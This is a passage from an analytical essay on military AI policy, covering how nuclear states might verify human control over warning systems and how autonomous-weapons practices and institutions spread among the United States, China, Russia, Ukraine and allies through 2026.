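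Even an honest demonstration would prove little, because inspectors could see that an officer was present but not whether the officer would have enough time in a crisis or would dare to contradict the computer. Verification would have to cover procedures, training and data sources, which are among a nuclear-armed state's most closely guarded secrets.

Governments could still make their promises clearer. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that they had no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to apply the principle of human control. Governments could start by agreeing on what counts as a "critical" action, and on whether a person who can only cancel a machine's action is in control. The five recognised nuclear powers have some experience of this, having published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in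 2015 under Chinese leadership. A shared definition would let other governments recognise a broken promise, although it would not make anyone comply.

Exchanges on doctrine could go further without revealing any code. Each state could explain whether software may raise the alert level by itself, how many independent sources must confirm an attack, and who may reject a warning. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify the features of AI systems that they all find destabilising and discuss them at forums such as the REAIM summits, though the future of those summits is now doubtful.

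Testing standards would address misplaced trust more directly. States could agree to test warning software with false, missing and deliberately altered data, and to include the operators in the tests to learn whether they notice the errors. They could keep the results secret and publish only the method. Each state would have a selfish reason to test honestly, because a false alarm could lead it to start a nuclear war by mistake.

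Sharing warning data would help more, since it would give each side a source outside its own software. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to set up a joint centre in Moscow for exchanging data on missile launches, but it never opened. A rival could feed false data into such a centre, so neither side could rely on it alone. The centre would be most useful when one country's computers showed an attack that the other knew it had not launched, provided the first country believed the denial.

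## How American military practice is copied, and by whom

Other governments cannot easily check an American promise about software, but they can watch what American forces buy, test and use in war. What they see may conflict with stated American policy. In early 2023 the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons, and the State Department published the Political Declaration. That August Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Hicks promised that Replicator would follow the directive. Even so, a foreign diplomat could conclude from these announcements that autonomous weapons need careful review, while a general in the same country could conclude that the army needs thousands of them.

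### Norms that nobody wrote down

In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, people campaign openly for a norm until governments accept it. Bode and Huelss (2018) argue in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* that norms also grow out of practice, meaning the regular ways armed forces develop, test and use weapons. They distinguish fundamental norms, about what is morally right, from procedural norms, about what works. A navy may let a computer pick targets only because the computer is faster. If many navies do this for decades, people may come to see it as proper and take "human control" to mean whatever those navies already do.

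In the 1960s, designers began to automate air defence systems because low-flying anti-ship missiles left operators too little time to react. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) lists the American Phalanx, the Russian AK-630M and the French Crotale as systems that can track and target fully automatically. By one estimate, 89 states operate some type of air defence system.

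Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems and looked closely at four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. Their cases include the Iranian airliner that an American cruiser destroyed in 1988 and the Patriot accidents of 2003. They found that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision. An operator may have almost nothing to do for hours, then a few seconds to judge the output of a machine that is hard to understand. They conclude that armed forces have tacitly accepted this smaller role as appropriate, which weakens the campaign for a stricter legal standard.

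The evidence that operators' work has changed is good, though accidents are a skewed sample because public inquiries rarely examine systems that work. The evidence for a norm is weaker. The European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* reports that Bode cannot watch Russian or Chinese exercises, so she compares public documents, informal conversations and similar civilian technology.

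One can also object that a habit is not a norm. Similarly, in international law, a common practice becomes customary law only if states follow it because they believe the law requires or allows it. A captain may switch on an automatic gun because a missile leaves no alternative, and still think a person ought to decide. The US Army's reaction to the Patriot accidents supports this objection. Hawley, a specialist in how people work with automated air defences, led the Army's effort to make Patriot crews more vigilant (Hawley 2017). The Army would have had less reason to make that effort if it had considered passive supervision appropriate. Bode and Watts reply that such changes were tactical and that nobody reconsidered whether to keep automating.

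In *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, Bode (2023) distinguishes what people find normal from what they think they ought to do, and argues that practice shapes both. According to the Asser Institute's *DILEMA Lecture by Dr Ingvild Bode*, she has also argued that the UN talks validated the air defence standard mostly by ignoring it. But silence is weak evidence of approval. Diplomats may have avoided the subject because a treaty that threatened existing air defences would lose the support of the states that own them.

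Directive 3000.09 is better evidence for the argument. American officials wrote a long-standing practice into a rule when they exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review, and they widened the exemption in 2023. This is roughly what Bode and Huelss would predict, although the example covers one country and only defensive weapons aimed at equipment.

The American example only partly explains the spread of automated air defence, because American, Soviet and French designers were all responding to the same kind of missile. American influence is clearer in exports, since a navy that buys Phalanx also adopts its division of labour between operator and machine.

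Practice with newer weapons is diverging from stated norms. The Turkish company STM advertised its Kargu-2 attack drone as having both autonomous and manual modes. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used it to attack militias autonomously. According to Bode, STM disputed this and described the operator as fully in charge, which suggests that the company saw something wrong with autonomous attack. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports that Ukraine uses some drones that strike without human approval in the last stage of flight. Russian jamming can cut the link to the operator, so Ukraine has a pressing reason to let the drone finish the attack.

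### What China took from American programmes

In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched what became known as the Third Offset Strategy. The first offset had relied on nuclear weapons, and the second on precision weapons, to make up for larger Soviet forces. The third would use robotics, autonomy and teams of people and machines to stay ahead of China and Russia.

Chinese military writers followed the strategy closely. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese armed forces, reviewed their work in 2017 and concluded that studying American programmes had influenced China's early thinking about AI in war. The victories of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, had also impressed these writers.

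China also seems to have copied American institutions. In 2017 it revealed a new military research committee, which Chinese media compared to DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds risky research. The next year it set up a "rapid response" team in Shenzhen to bring commercial technology into the armed forces, similar to the office the Pentagon opened in Silicon Valley in 2015. These similarities are better evidence of copying than timing alone. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* lists Project Maven, the Pentagon's April 2017 programme for analysing drone video with AI, just before China's civil AI plan of July 2017, but three months is hardly enough time to write a national plan in response.

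Some Chinese hardware appeared soon after similar American hardware. In January 2017 the Pentagon announced that it had flown a swarm of 103 small drones, and that June a Chinese state company reported flying 119. In 2020 the naval analyst H I Sutton identified a Chinese vessel that looked almost the same as the US Navy's Sea Hunter, an uncrewed submarine-tracking ship with an unusual three-hulled shape. The swarm could be the result of competition for prestige between engineers who had reached the same point independently, but the ship's resemblance is harder to explain without copying.

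China's clearest precedent for an autonomous weapon came from Israel, not the United States. In the 1990s China bought the Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts for radars, and it later displayed a very similar weapon of its own. In 2004 and 2005 the United States pressed Israel not to return Harpies that China had sent back for work, because it feared that Israel would upgrade them.

Chinese doctrine has borrowed less directly. In 2021 China's armed forces adopted "multi-domain precision warfare", a concept that uses data and AI to find weak points in an enemy's network and strike them from several directions. It resembles the American plan to link every sensor to every weapon, but it is meant to break the network that plan would create. Because China studies the American military in order to defeat it, it has reason to develop counters to American weapons as well as its own versions of them.

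China also describes and organises its use of military AI in its own way. Its leaders treat "intelligentization", the adoption of AI, as a stage of military development that follows mechanisation and computer networks. In 2020 they made it part of the plan to modernise the armed forces by 2035. Chinese writers are especially interested in AI that helps commanders decide, perhaps because China has not fought a major war since 1979 and its leaders have openly criticised their officers' judgment. The Belfer Center finds that China has not formalised principles for military AI like the Pentagon's, though its officers studied American drones and could as easily have translated the American principles.

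### Russia as an imitator

Russia founded its Advanced Research Foundation in 2012 on the model of DARPA, two years before the Third Offset. In September 2017, after both Project Maven and the Chinese plan were announced, Vladimir Putin predicted that the leader in AI would rule the world. Shortages of money and technology have limited Russia's efforts since then. When Russia sent the Uran-9, an armed ground robot, to Syria in 2018, operators repeatedly lost contact with it.

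Since 2022 Russia has learned more from the war in Ukraine than from American programmes. It bought Iran's Shahed-136 attack drones, then built its own version in large numbers. In November 2025 it announced that it had formed a branch for uncrewed systems, copying one that Ukraine had set up more than a year earlier. Russia also gets some American technology despite export controls. Ukrainian military intelligence has reported finding small American-made Nvidia computers in Russian drones that can recognise targets.

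### After Replicator

Several American partners now plan to use cheap drones in large numbers, but the dates suggest that most of them were not following Replicator:

| Date | Country | Step | Likely cause or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Taiwan | State-backed drive to build drones at home | Ukraine |
| August 2023 | United States | Replicator | The size of China's forces, and Ukraine |
| September 2023 | South Korea | Drone Operations Command | North Korean drones that crossed the border in December 2022 |
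| February 2024 | Britain | Drone strategy worth £4.5 billion over ten years | Ukraine |
| June 2024 | Ukraine | Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch | Its own war |
| August 2025 | Japan | Budget request for SHIELD, a plan to defend the coast with drones | Ukraine, and possibly Replicator |

Japan's SHIELD plan is the most similar to American military thinking. It would combine large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines against an invading fleet, and American commanders have described a similar defence of Taiwan. But Japan faces the same Chinese navy across similar waters, so its planners might well have reached the same idea without American help.

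Replicator's results also gave other governments little reason to copy it. By its deadline in August 2025, it had reportedly delivered hundreds of systems instead of thousands. Governments that wanted to know whether cheap drones worked could learn much more from Ukraine, where they could see the results every day. A government that copied Replicator before the deadline was copying an American plan that had not yet been shown to work, which looks more like emulation than learning.

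Sales have spread American practice more directly. In June 2024 the United States approved selling Taiwan about a thousand attack drones from two companies that also supplied Replicator. NATO had already adopted principles modelled on the Pentagon's, and in 2025 it bought its own version of the Maven Smart System, the American software that grew out of Project Maven, for military intelligence and planning at its headquarters.

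Partners have also created new offices for military AI. The Pentagon opened its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018. India set up a defence AI agency in 2019, Britain opened a Defence AI Centre in 2022, and France and South Korea created similar bodies in 2024. The British name resembles the American one, but a ministry trying to coordinate scattered AI projects could think of a central office without a foreign model. Partners continued to set up these offices even though the Pentagon was already merging its own centre into a larger organisation by 2022.

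### The American turn of 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House memorandum requires an update of Directive 3000.09 and gives agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies. It also requires them to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

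Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the order as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, accuses it of paying "lip service" to rights. The order still requires testing and keeps commanders accountable, so it loosens American rules without abolishing them.

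It also rescinds President Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance, which had banned removing a human from the loop for actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. The policy probably still stands, since the United States had renewed its promise to keep a human in the loop at the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference only weeks earlier. The replacement guidance also includes a classified annex that could restate the ban. But foreign governments can now see that the United States has withdrawn one of the internal rules that supported its public promise.

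The order justifies the hurry partly by accusing America's competitors of using AI and autonomous technology with "little regard for appropriate human oversight". Chinese writers had likewise treated American programmes as a reason for China to move faster. Each side can use the other's weapons to justify its own, even if neither copies the other's design.

On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the Pentagon's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Most such commands direct forces that the Army, Navy and other services have trained and equipped. This one would have some of a service's powers, so that it could connect the people who buy drones with those who use them. *U.S. creates new Autonomous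 Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants it in place by 1 October 2027 and needs legislation from Congress.

Vincent reported that a Pentagon memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for choosing a commander. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed forces quickly and to win "the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more on defence than the attack cost. The published mission statement does not mention human judgment, though the command would still have to follow the directive.

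Foreign governments have so far shown little public reaction to the new American command for autonomous warfare. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), from China's state news agency, reported the plan without comment, including the Pentagon's request for $74 billion for drones and defences against them, which would triple American spending on autonomous warfare. The command is too recent for anyone to have copied it, but the size of the budget may impress foreign planners more than the new headquarters.

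### What the United States borrowed

The new command draws partly on foreign experience. In his speech Hegseth argued that Ukraine's experience showed "the need for a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt", rather than the value of any one drone. Ukraine had created its separate drone branch two years earlier, and its units often work directly with manufacturers to change designs within weeks. The American plan to link troops, engineers and entrepreneurs follows the same idea, though Hegseth proposed a combatant command rather than a separate branch. This is a fairly clear case of the United States learning from another country, because he named the country and the practice and drew a conclusion from its results.

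The United States has also copied an enemy's weapon, Iran's Shahed-136. This slow, triangular drone carries an explosive warhead over long distances and costs far less than a cruise missile. After Russia fired thousands of them at Ukraine, the Arizona company SpektreWorks developed a drone called LUCAS from the Iranian design, at a reported price of about $35,000 each. The Pentagon displayed it in July 2025 and sent a squadron to the Middle East that December. American forces first used it in combat in 2026, against Iran.

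Iran had earlier copied an American drone. It captured an RQ-170 spy drone in 2011 and built aircraft with a very similar shape. Each government copied the other's drones but not its rules for using them. The basic Shahed flies to coordinates that someone sets before launch, so the United States could adopt it without changing its policy on autonomous weapons.

### Whether restraint would spread too

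Supporters of American restraint argue that other states would follow it. If the United States kept strict limits on autonomous weapons, they say, its allies would have a standard to adopt, and its rivals would have less of an excuse and perhaps less to fear. Opponents reply that rivals copy only American capabilities, so restraint would leave American troops with slower weapons and gain nothing in return.

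The United States has never given up a useful autonomous weapon and waited to see whether others would follow, so the best evidence on whether states copy American restraint comes from other weapons. In April 2022 it promised not to destroy satellites in tests of ground-launched missiles. More than thirty countries, including American allies, made the same promise. America's rivals China and Russia did not, and neither did India. Those three are the only other countries to have destroyed satellites in such tests.

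Rivals sometimes match American restraint. In September 1991 President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and from its ships, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Gorbachev had his own reason to do so, because the Soviet Union was breaking up and Moscow feared losing control of warheads in the republics. Earlier, after Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union made a similar promise by joining a treaty banning them, but then secretly ran a huge programme to make them.

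Whether a rival copies American restraint seems to depend less on the American example than on whether restraint already suits the rival. The Chinese government wants the Communist Party to keep firm control of the armed forces. In a 2024 review of dozens of Chinese journal articles, the analyst Sam Bresnick found that Chinese defence experts also worried about technical obstacles to military AI. Both are reasons for China to keep people in charge of some systems, whatever the Pentagon does. They apply much less to a cheap drone that loses its radio link near the target. An army that forbids automatic attack in that situation may lose the drone, and an enemy that allows it will gain an immediate advantage.

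China has borrowed American institutions as well as machines, so rivals do not copy only capability. But capability is much easier to see. A foreign officer can count the drones in a swarm or study the wreck of one, whereas a weapon that Pentagon reviewers reject leaves no public trace. Publishing even a few such decisions would give other armed forces an example of restraint to study, though it would reduce military secrecy somewhat.

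American restraint would also influence rivals less now than it might have in 2014, when the Third Offset made the American military the obvious one to watch. Armed forces can now learn to use cheap drones from Ukraine, Russia and Iran, and China makes many of the parts. If the United States stopped buying such drones, its allies might hesitate, but other states could still learn how to use them from the war in Ukraine.
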